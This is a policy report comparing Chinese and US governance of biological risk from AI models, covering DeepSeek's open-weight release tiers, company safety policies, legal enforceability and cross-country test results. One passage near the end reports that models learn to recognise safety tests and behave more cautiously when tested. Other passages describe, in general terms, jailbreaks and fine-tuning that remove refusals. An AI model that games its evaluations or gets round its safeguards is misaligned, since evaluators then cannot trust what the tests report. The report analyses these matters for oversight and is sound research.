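In November 2025 the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control that links AI to chemical risks but not to biological ones. According to AI Safety in China, it is apparently the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals. The white paper also calls for limiting proliferation risks from AI and keeping weapon systems under human control.

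The omission is odd, since version 2.0 had warned about both chemical and biological weapons two months earlier. Chinese diplomats may simply have had less recent work on biology to report. China had recently co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has its own inspectors and a large technical staff. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable body. This explanation seems more likely than a decision that AI poses no biological risk.

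The white paper states the position of the central government, whereas the Framework comes from a standards committee. The Framework nevertheless gives better support for the claim that China's leadership has accepted the biological risk of AI as a matter for arms control. Neither document imposes a duty on companies.

### Early sign of binding rules, or a list of risks

Sheehan and Singer argue that the Framework matters because binding rules tend to follow it, and they expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in force by that autumn. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks, and the July 2026 draft standard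 on grading AI applications appears to be the result.

They also argue that the Framework is meant mainly for readers in China. TC260 published an English translation of 2.0, but it released the text during a domestic cybersecurity week instead of waiting a week for the UN General Assembly, the obvious place to impress foreign governments. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds that the CAC has a bureaucratic motive, because the yearly updates help it keep its influence over AI policy.

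This evidence is good for the Framework in general but weak for biology. The CAC had required labels on some AI-generated content since 2023, before the Framework existed, so it might have issued the labelling standards without it. GB/T 45654-2025, the most important standard in the filing, does not mention biological weapons, although version 1.0 was already public when TC260 settled the standard's text. More than two years after version 1.0, no Chinese standard is known to require a test for biological misuse or the removal of weapons data from training.

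Sheehan and Singer acknowledge that version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks without making clear which matter most to the Communist Party, and that control of political content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* similarly said that, before the spring of 2026, Beijing had raised AI safety for discussion but had not settled on a position.

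The Framework's treatment of biological weapons is better evidence of what Chinese experts worry about than of what companies will soon have to do. The Framework's yearly revisions make it easy to add or drop a risk. A TC260 standard that named weapons data or set a separate pass rate for biology would be a stronger sign of coming rules.

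## Company policies on biological risk and the release of model weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models, published a policy on December 3, 2026 that sets conditions for releasing a model's weights. The policy covers four areas, including chemical and biological risk. Neither the United States nor China restricts the publication of weights on biological grounds, so company policies largely determine whether anyone can download a model with dangerous biological capabilities. Companies write these policies themselves and can change them, but published commitments can be legally enforceable in some circumstances.

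### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek's 12-page policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has nearly the same four areas, and DeepSeek calls them "systemic risks", the term in the EU's AI Act. European law therefore probably influenced the policy at least as much as anything from the Chinese government.

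For each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In biology, the second question is mostly whether the model refuses dangerous requests, since the harmful intent comes from the user.

DeepSeek then compares the model with two reference groups, the strongest models that anyone can download and the leading closed models, and assigns it a tier:

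| Tier | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards and committee approval; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

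*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that DeepSeek sets the tier separately in each area and ignores overall rankings. This is sensible for biology, because a model with mediocre scores in most subjects could still be unusually good at virology.

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The policy doesn't define the margin in numbers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment and does not promise to publish its full analyses of the margin. Outsiders could therefore know that DeepSeek found a margin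 but be unable to check whether it was large enough.

#### Testing without the service's safeguards

DeepSeek approves its hosted service and its weights separately. Downloaded weights do not include the filters on its website and API, so DeepSeek tests every candidate for open-weight release without those filters.

This test is necessary but probably too weak. It removes the filters around the model, but the accounts of the policy do not mention removing the refusals DeepSeek trained into the model itself. An attacker with the weights can undo those refusals by fine-tuning.

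*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard, recommending that developers fine-tune a model for misuse before publishing it to find out what a well-resourced attacker could get from it. OpenAI did this for biology before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. DeepSeek could adopt the same test without changing its tiers.

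L2 models must also have strict safeguards, and DeepSeek says it will prioritize those that keep working after release, though few do. Tse and colleagues consider filtering hazardous content out of training data one of the most durable safeguards, and TC260 also advises excluding weapons data. DeepSeek says it cleans and filters its training data, but it is not clear whether it removes research on dangerous pathogens.

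#### Who decides

A new AI science and technology ethics committee oversees the policy and must approve the publication of any L2 or L3 weights. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs, from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. No seat is reserved for a biologist, but *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek will invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of the teams that release them, which helps keep release deadlines from influencing evaluations.

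China's ethics review rules already require organisations that do ethically sensitive AI research to have ethics committees, so DeepSeek may have needed one anyway. But it chose the tiers and the safety margin itself. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek faces this conflict because its international reputation comes mainly from its open weights.

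### How a rival's release changes the tier

The tiers depend on other companies' models, so a model can move to a lower tier without changing. The scores below are invented results from one test, on fixing failed virology experiments. DeepSeek would use several tests and its experts' judgment.

| Situation | Best open model | Best closed model | DeepSeek's model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a rival's open release | 50 | 75 | 58 | L2 |
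| After a rival publishes weights that score 62 | 62 | 75 | 58 | L1 |
| Before a new closed model | 62 | 75 | 78 | L3 |
| After a closed model that scores 85 | 62 | 85 | 78 | L2 |

In the first pair, DeepSeek needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. If a rival then publishes its own weights, DeepSeek no longer needs either, even though DeepSeek's model would help a novice exactly as much as before.

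One objection is that the threshold rises with the models already on the market. If every developer uses the same method, the least careful one sets the standard for all the others. A company may also benefit from its own earlier releases. Once DeepSeek has published a strong L2 model, its next model could be compared with that one and rated L1.

DeepSeek's defenders can argue that a release should be judged only by the risk it adds, a point Tse and colleagues make in general terms. On this view, if attackers can already download a model that scores 62, withholding one that scores 58 would make no one safer and would deprive researchers and small companies of a useful tool.

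The reply is fairly convincing for two models of similar size, but a smaller model can add risk even if it is less capable. Running the largest open models takes expensive hardware and some engineering skill, which limits who can misuse them. Far more people would be able to use a model that scores 58 and runs on a home computer than one that scores 62 and needs a rack of servers. DeepSeek's tiers, as described, compare capability and leave out the cost of running the model.

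The second pair in the table is harder to defend. A closed model's new capabilities do not help an attacker if its developer blocks dangerous requests. The model that scores 78 would still be by far the most capable model anyone could download, so it would add as much risk as before, but it would no longer need a documented safety margin.

Small increases in risk can also add up over successive releases, so Tse and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the cumulative increase. DeepSeek says it will record each model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk. It also requires a red-line analysis for every model that matches or beats the best open model, so its red lines would stop the accumulation if they stayed fixed.

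The simplest improvement would be to do that analysis in biology for every model, whatever its tier. The comparison with rivals could then determine how much extra scrutiny a model gets, but could not exempt it from the fixed limit.

### The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

American developers started publishing such policies in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that most cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but differ in their thresholds, how often developers test and what developers promise to do. For example, some developers promise only to pause development in a serious case, while others' promises include deleting the model's weights.

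The biological thresholds are more alike. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, identifies a shared threshold of whether a model helps non-experts create biological threats significantly more than other resources do. The agreement is useful, but each company still decides how much help is significant.

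These are the main thresholds in the versions that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared in November 2025:

| Company and policy | First major threshold for biology | What the company promises at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the weights |
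| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Sufficient safeguards before release, and stronger security |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | The model gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add severe expected harm | A reviewed case that the remaining risk is acceptable before general release, and stronger security |

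Anthropic and OpenAI also have a higher level. Anthropic's applies to models that could substantially help a state weapons programme. OpenAI's applies to models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the work without human intervention. At that level, OpenAI promises safeguards during development as well as before release.

OpenAI differs most clearly from DeepSeek in using 2021 as its baseline. Because that baseline predates modern chatbots, a model's assessed danger does not fall when rivals publish strong models. California's SB 53 likewise does not count other AI models as public sources.

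OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This is better than an automatic change of tier because OpenAI has to defend the decision in public.

Companies can also rewrite the whole policy. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless the company could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful competitors carried on. That may be right, but Anthropic kept the promise only until doing so became a disadvantage.

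### Shared Chinese texts

Chinese companies made joint safety commitments before any of them published a policy as detailed as DeepSeek's. The AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese trade body with close ties to the industry ministry, issued the commitments in December 2024. Seventeen companies signed at first, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). They promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. The commitments do not appear to name biological weapons or require thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

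The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024 go further on thresholds by encouraging companies to identify red lines for worrying capabilities and plan what to do if a model crosses them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first signatories. Both sets of commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty for companies that break them.

#### The framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory

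The most detailed Chinese text on biological thresholds is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. Neither organisation is a commercial developer. They published version 2.0 a year later.

The framework has two kinds of limit. A yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and more oversight. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and crossing it can lead a developer to restrict the model's release or further work on it. The biological red lines in the first version included "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

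The first version paired these lines with two published benchmarks: WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks. Both are cheap to run and easy to repeat. They can show that a model has enough knowledge to be worrying, which makes them suitable for a yellow line, but a red line about lowering barriers needs a study of uplift.

Version 2.0 keeps red lines for biological threats and also has them for chemical threats. DeepSeek's policy refers to the red-line categories in Version 2.0, so a voluntary text by two outside organisations has already influenced a major developer's release decisions. Concordia AI also tested a recent DeepSeek model at DeepSeek's request. Few Chinese organisations can match Concordia AI's expertise, but it now both helps to write the limits and judges models against them. A second independent evaluator would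 make the results more credible.

#### The companion framework for open weights

Many of the safeguards in version 2.0, such as checking users' identities or filtering what they send, require the developer to keep control of the model. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published the companion text by Tse and colleagues, which adapts the framework to open weights. It recommends full release for models with broadly acceptable risk, restricted or staged release for those with tolerable risk, and no release for those that cross a red line.

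They mainly argue that an open-weight model should reach a given danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can monitor them. They would also consider how well society can withstand misuse, for example through mandatory screening of DNA orders. This makes sense for a service in one country but is difficult to apply to weights. A developer in Beijing cannot publish a model only for countries that screen DNA orders, so the protections that matter are those of the least prepared country where someone might use it.

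Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, citing dual-use risks. It first gave the model to selected security partners, then opened access more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Such a delay protects better against hacking than against biological misuse. Software companies can use the extra weeks to fix flaws that the model finds, but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in that time. For biological risk, a staged release is useful mainly if the developer is willing to withhold the weights.

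#### Which Chinese developers have published anything

DeepSeek is the only large Chinese developer known to have published its own policy that makes the release of weights depend on biological risk. Z.ai has co-written a general framework but does not commit in it to following every part. Alibaba has signed the industry alliance's commitments, but neither it nor Moonshot AI appears to have published a comparable policy. In 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American AI evaluation organisation METR, listed twelve developers with published policies, none of them Chinese.

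A company without a published policy may still have run tests. DIGITIMES cited a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, without disclosing when or what it covered. Experts said Beijing's wariness about AI risks makes companies afraid that disclosure would damage confidence in their products. American companies often benefit from publishing their tests because the results make them look responsible to investors and customers. DeepSeek's new policy should reduce this difference in disclosure, since it requires each future model card to name the risks DeepSeek assessed, summarise the results and give reasons for the release.

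### When a company's promise binds it

A published policy is voluntary when a company adopts it, but it can later become legally binding. The clearest example is California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A contract with a customer or a government agency can also make a company's promise binding.

#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under the Federal Trade Commission Act. To prove deception, it must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was important to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

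The commission has used this power for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies, many of which no law had required. It could do the same with safety policies. If a company said that it tested every model for biological uplift before release but had skipped the test, the statement would be false and fairly easy to disprove. If the company had promised only to "consider" appropriate safeguards, the commission would have a much weaker case.

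The commission might also struggle to show that the claim mattered to consumers. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with spreadsheets may not care about its virology tests. The commission's general presumption that explicit claims are important would help. However, the law exists to protect buyers, and the likely victims of a pathogen are people who never used the product.

Penalties for a first violation are usually light. The Federal Trade Commission typically obtains an order requiring the company to stop, and can seek large fines if the company breaks the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the commission accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. This is a serious weakness for biological risk, because the first violation might be the one that causes serious harm.

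According to CBS News, the commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and the requests covered safety incidents and safeguards. A subpoena demands information and is not an accusation. The inquiry is not known to involve any promise about biology, but it could show whether the commission regards a safety policy as a claim to consumers.

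#### Chinese equivalents

China has no close equivalent to the FTC, but its Anti-Unfair Competition Law bans false or misleading commercial claims about a product's performance, quality or functions. Market regulators can fine a company up to 2 million yuan (about $280,000) in serious cases. The law would most naturally apply to DeepSeek's model cards, because a false statement that a model had passed its biological tests is a claim about a specific product. A general promise to manage risk is closer to a statement of intent.

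Under China's Standardization Law, if a company publicly declares that its product follows a particular standard, including one it wrote itself, the product must meet that standard's technical requirements, and the company can be liable in civil law if it does not. DeepSeek published its text as a policy summary, so this rule probably does not apply, but it could if DeepSeek turned the tests into a declared company standard.

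The policy could also matter in a lawsuit after an attack, because Chinese judges would consider which precautions were technically possible. A company that described a test in its policy would have trouble arguing that the test was impractical. Cautious lawyers may therefore be reluctant to let a company publish detailed promises.

No Chinese regulator or court is known to have used any of these rules to enforce an AI company's promise about biological risk.

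### Whether either country restricts open weights

No US federal law requires permission to publish a model's weights. In July 2024, the Commerce Department under Biden concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, though it recommended monitoring the risks. An export rule from January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, and its AI Action Plan encourages open models.

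A future US restriction on releasing model weights would face a constitutional challenge, because American courts have treated some computer code as speech. The government would have a stronger case for blocking the release of a single model shown to make biological misuse easier than for a general ban. Bills now before Congress could let the government block such a release, but none has passed.

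China does not restrict open weights on biological grounds either. Its filing rules cover services offered to the public, and TC260's warnings about open models are advisory. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could certainly stop companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. He infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3.

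Some observers took a July 2026 speech by Xi, in which he called for encouraging "open source and openness", as an endorsement of open weights. Webster disagrees because Xi also called for security and control in the same speech. Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance openness with security and control. It has good reasons to wait, because open models bring Chinese companies users and goodwill abroad, and a shortage of advanced chips makes it hard for those companies to serve every user themselves.

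Webster doubts that fear of political dissidents would lead to a crackdown, since China already monitors its internet closely, but he thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might. Biological risk seems at least as plausible a reason, because surveillance at home would not protect China from a pathogen that someone made abroad with a Chinese model.

Each government also has to consider what the other allows. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* describes how the popularity of Chinese open models exposes the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. An American whom Anthropic bans for asking about pathogens can download a Chinese model instead. If only one country restricted the release of weights, its residents could still use weights from the other, though the restriction would help whenever that country's companies had the most capable model.

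## What tests show about models from each country

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models refuse dangerous biology questions more often than the Chinese models that testers have compared with them, and the best American models are also somewhat more capable. Few tests have used the same procedure on models from both countries, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Each country's rules probably explain little of the gap, because it was already visible in 2025, when no US law in force required a safeguard against biological misuse.

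### Three ways to measure

A knowledge test gives a model questions with known answers. Some are multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics, and others describe a laboratory procedure containing a mistake that the model must find. Experts can take the same tests to provide a human baseline. A high score does not show that a novice could use the knowledge. Scores can also be too high if the model saw the questions in training, or too low if it refuses to answer them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that builds such tests, acknowledges in its *2025 in Review* that how scores translate into real-world risk "remains an open question".

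In a refusal test, researchers ask a model for help it should not give and count how often it complies. This measures the model's safeguards but reveals little about its ability. For example, a model that answers every dangerous question confidently but wrongly scores worse than one that answers a tenth of them correctly and refuses the rest. A good test also includes harmless questions, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

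The hardest requests to judge are those that could come from either a scientist or an attacker. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, describes a benchmark for such requests that the company Scale AI built with advice from government experts, but it covers chemistry and not biology. (Sehwag calls the government partner the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which seems to be a new name for CAISI.)

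Uplift trials, which compare people with and without a model on a laboratory or planning task, come closest to measuring what regulators want to know. But most are small, and companies have often replaced the models by the time the results come out. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that researchers should study the whole chain of steps to a biological attack, including access to materials, skills and facilities, instead of only a model's capabilities. A laboratory trial covers more of that chain than a quiz does, but no ethical trial could cover all of it.

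### Tests of Chinese models

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared 18 models, including Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba and American models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In biology, the lab tested whether the models could find errors in experimental procedures, what hazardous knowledge they had and how often they refused to share it. No model crossed a red line in any of the seven risk areas. For biological and chemical risks, the lab could not rule out that most of the models were in its yellow (early-warning) zone, and it said a firmer conclusion would need detailed threat modelling.

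That result doesn't show a difference between the two countries' models, because "most models" included American ones. It is also old, and the laboratory's February 2026 update covered five areas but seems to have left out biology.

Concordia AI began publishing regular comparisons later in 2025. Its first monitoring report, summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, covered models from 15 developers worldwide. Concordia AI combines capability and safety scores into a risk index, and the highest index for biology rose by 38% in a year. The index stayed low throughout for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. It rose early and then fell for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models, and rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan models.

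The same report includes two tests of how often models refuse harmful biology questions:

| Test | Models that refused more than 80% | Models at the low end |
|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | 40% | 35% refused fewer than half |
| SOSBench-Bio | 15% | 35% refused fewer than a fifth |

The two tests' results differ so much that a refusal rate means little without the name of the test. Both suggest that weak biological safeguards were common across the industry. On a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

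#### CAISI's evaluations

The US government's testers have published at least five evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025, but only one seems to include a test of biological misuse. The first, on DeepSeek, covered hacking, scams and censorship, among other topics. CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking's general science knowledge, and CAISI (2026) did the same for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it placed about eight months behind the leading American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking.

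The gap between Chinese and US models on general science tests is fairly small. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. The test is too easy to separate current models well, and it does not specifically measure hazardous knowledge.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) compared how Chinese and American models responded to sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, answered less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI scored whether the models complied and how detailed their answers were, but not whether the answers were correct.

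CAISI also tested the models under different conditions. It ran the American models as the public gets them, including any filters their developers add to catch dangerous biology questions, and the Chinese models from downloaded weights, without such filters. The results fairly compare what a user can get from each model, but they are a poor measure of how well the companies trained their models to refuse. CAISI notes that its results for open-weight models are a lower bound on misuse, because people with the weights can remove the refusals.

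#### Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The most detailed recent test of a Chinese model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), from late November. It compared the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and the version's own predecessor. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 16 tests of capability, 13 of behaviour and 7 of resistance to attack in the assessment.

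In biology, DeepSeek's model beat human baselines on some benchmarks. Concordia AI thinks the model may reduce the knowledge needed for tasks such as troubleshooting experiments and interpreting DNA and protein sequences. The model's dangerous capabilities were still below those of the best open and closed models in every area. According to Le Monde Informatique, the evaluators stressed that the results do not show that the model could help with every stage of developing a biological weapon.

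The results on safeguards are more worrying. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Adding external guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Most of the effective protection against a determined user may therefore be outside the model, and people who download the weights do not get it.

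If external filters affect other models as much as they affect DeepSeek's, a large part of the gap CAISI found when it evaluated GLM-5.2 could come from testing one group with filters and the other without.

#### Which tests covered biology

| Test | Chinese models | Biological misuse covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab, July 2025 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Yes: knowledge, troubleshooting and refusals |
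| Concordia AI's monitoring, third quarter of 2025 | Several families | Yes: knowledge, troubleshooting and refusals |
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek | Apparently not |
| CAISI, November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | No, only general science |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | No, only general science |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, with other Chinese models for comparison | Refusals only |
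| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | No |
| Concordia AI, November 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 | Yes: capability and safeguards |

Other Chinese testers have also left out biology. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group, all of which examined how the model behaves as an agent. In November 2025, a think tank under China's industry ministry published a long report on AI safety that did not discuss biological weapons. The think tank observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, according to AI Safety in China. The national standard behind the filing also emphasises compliance.

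### Tests of American models

Most of the public evidence on American models comes from their developers. Three results from 2025 show how the leading companies' judgments changed:

- Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached its threshold for biological and similar risks. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that some answers were precise and potentially actionable, but that the model did not consistently get a user through the key bottlenecks.
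- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with its stronger protections, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for them.
- In July, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology. It called this a precaution and said that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

The three results can't be compared directly because each company used its own tests and its own definition of too much help. "Could not rule out" can mean either that a model looks dangerous or that the test was too weak to show whether it is. All three models are also several generations old.

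Outside evaluators also found high capability. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory work, whereas expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing, says that models are rapidly passing expert baselines. The institute got around the safeguards of every system it tested, but its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to break the biological safeguards of one model as those of another released six months earlier.

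### Trials with people

In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts scored the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and those with the model averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much. This is a large effect, but each group had only about ten people, and writing a plan is much easier than producing a pathogen.

A larger trial by Scale AI and SecureBio, published in February 2026, gave novices difficult written biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with the internet alone, and they outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the participants did not know how to use them effectively. About 90% of participants said that safeguards gave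 them little difficulty.

Results in a real laboratory were much weaker. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone for a series of harmless laboratory tasks. Together, the tasks resembled the work needed to make a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

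Those percentages correspond to four people and five people, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial could also have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 times.

The findings of the two 2026 publications can be reconciled. Models helped a great deal when the answer was text, and less when a beginner had to do the work by hand. This supports the objection that written tests overstate the risk. But the laboratory trial is little reassurance now, because it used models from mid-2025. Newer models are far more capable, and people have had more practice using them.

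Uplift is the measure that matters most for biological risk, but no published trial seems to have compared the uplift from a Chinese model with that from an American one yet.

### Whether the rules explain the difference

American law was probably not the main cause, given the timing. Trump revoked the federal reporting requirement in January 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect a year later. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their stronger biological safeguards between those dates, under their own policies, when no binding American law required them to block biology questions. Law could still have had some influence, because the companies may have expected regulation and European rules on general-purpose models were coming into force.

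China required filing throughout this period, and its filing benchmark included a refusal test from early 2024. Chinese models still refused fewer biology questions than Claude and GPT models did. The required tests did not have to include biology questions, so there was little reason to expect the rules to affect these refusals. The difference is therefore not evidence that the rules made Chinese models less safe.

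Chinese rules do seem to affect how models answer questions about politics, the subject the rules emphasise. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of a set of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but 7% when asked in English. Some of this could come from the Chinese text in its training data. Still, if officials tested models on biology as seriously as they do on politics, companies would probably train for it.

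Differences between companies in the same country also point to company policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest grade and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and France's Mistral. Anthropic and xAI operate under the same federal and Californian laws. The index grades safety practices as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about biology.

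Lower capability could explain part of the gap in refusals, but it doesn't seem enough to explain all of it unless GLM-5.2 is unusually poor at biology. A company has less reason to spend money on biological safeguards if its model can't help much with misuse, and American policies tie stronger protections to capability. But CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and OpenAI was already using its stronger biological safeguards on models weaker than GPT-5.2.

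Whether a model's weights are open probably matters more than which country's rules applied to its developer, because those rules make little difference once someone has removed the model's refusals. Most of the Chinese models in these tests have open weights, while the best American ones are closed. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for biological misuse, it found the result at most slightly ahead of existing open models, including Chinese ones.

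### The testers' interests

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. When it released its first DeepSeek evaluation, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the report made clear that "American AI dominates". Others use the evaluations to argue for restrictions. A contributor to Just Security cites CAISI's findings of weak safeguards in calling for the United States to "degrade China's AI developers".

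DeepSeek paid Concordia AI a fee, agreed in advance, for its evaluation. Concordia AI says that DeepSeek had no part in the tests and could not change or veto the findings. Shanghai AI Laboratory also develops models, but none of the 18 it tested were its own. In early 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that DeepSeek's model had performed worse than any other on one of Anthropic's biological safety tests. Anthropic had relevant expertise, but DeepSeek was a competitor.

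The results still have some value, especially those that go against the tester's interest, which deserve more trust than those that support it. Concordia AI reported a large weakness in its client's safeguards, and CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 did better than other Chinese models. Selective publication is a greater problem. A tester can publish accurate results about a rival country's models and nothing about its own country's, as CAISI seems to have done on biology since 2024.

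Refusal scores may also be misleading, because a model that behaves more cautiously when it recognises a test would score better than its ordinary behaviour warrants. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising a test to nearly matching American models at it within a few months. If American models show this extra caution more often than Chinese ones, the gap between the countries is smaller than it appears.

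### A comparison that would isolate the rules

A better comparison would match models by biological capability and by how people get them, comparing open models with open models and hosted services with hosted services. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) partly does this by including an American open-weight model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned the study, so a neutral tester should repeat the design. Testers would ask each model the same questions with and without external filters, and specialists would check whether the answers were right.

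Matching still would not separate law from company policy. For that, testers need a rule that changes for some companies and not for others. Suppose TC260 adds a separate pass rate for biology. In an invented example, Chinese services refuse 45% of harmful biology questions before the change and 75% after it, while American services go from 80% to 88% over the same months:

estimated effect = (75 − 45) − (88 − 80) = 22 percentage points

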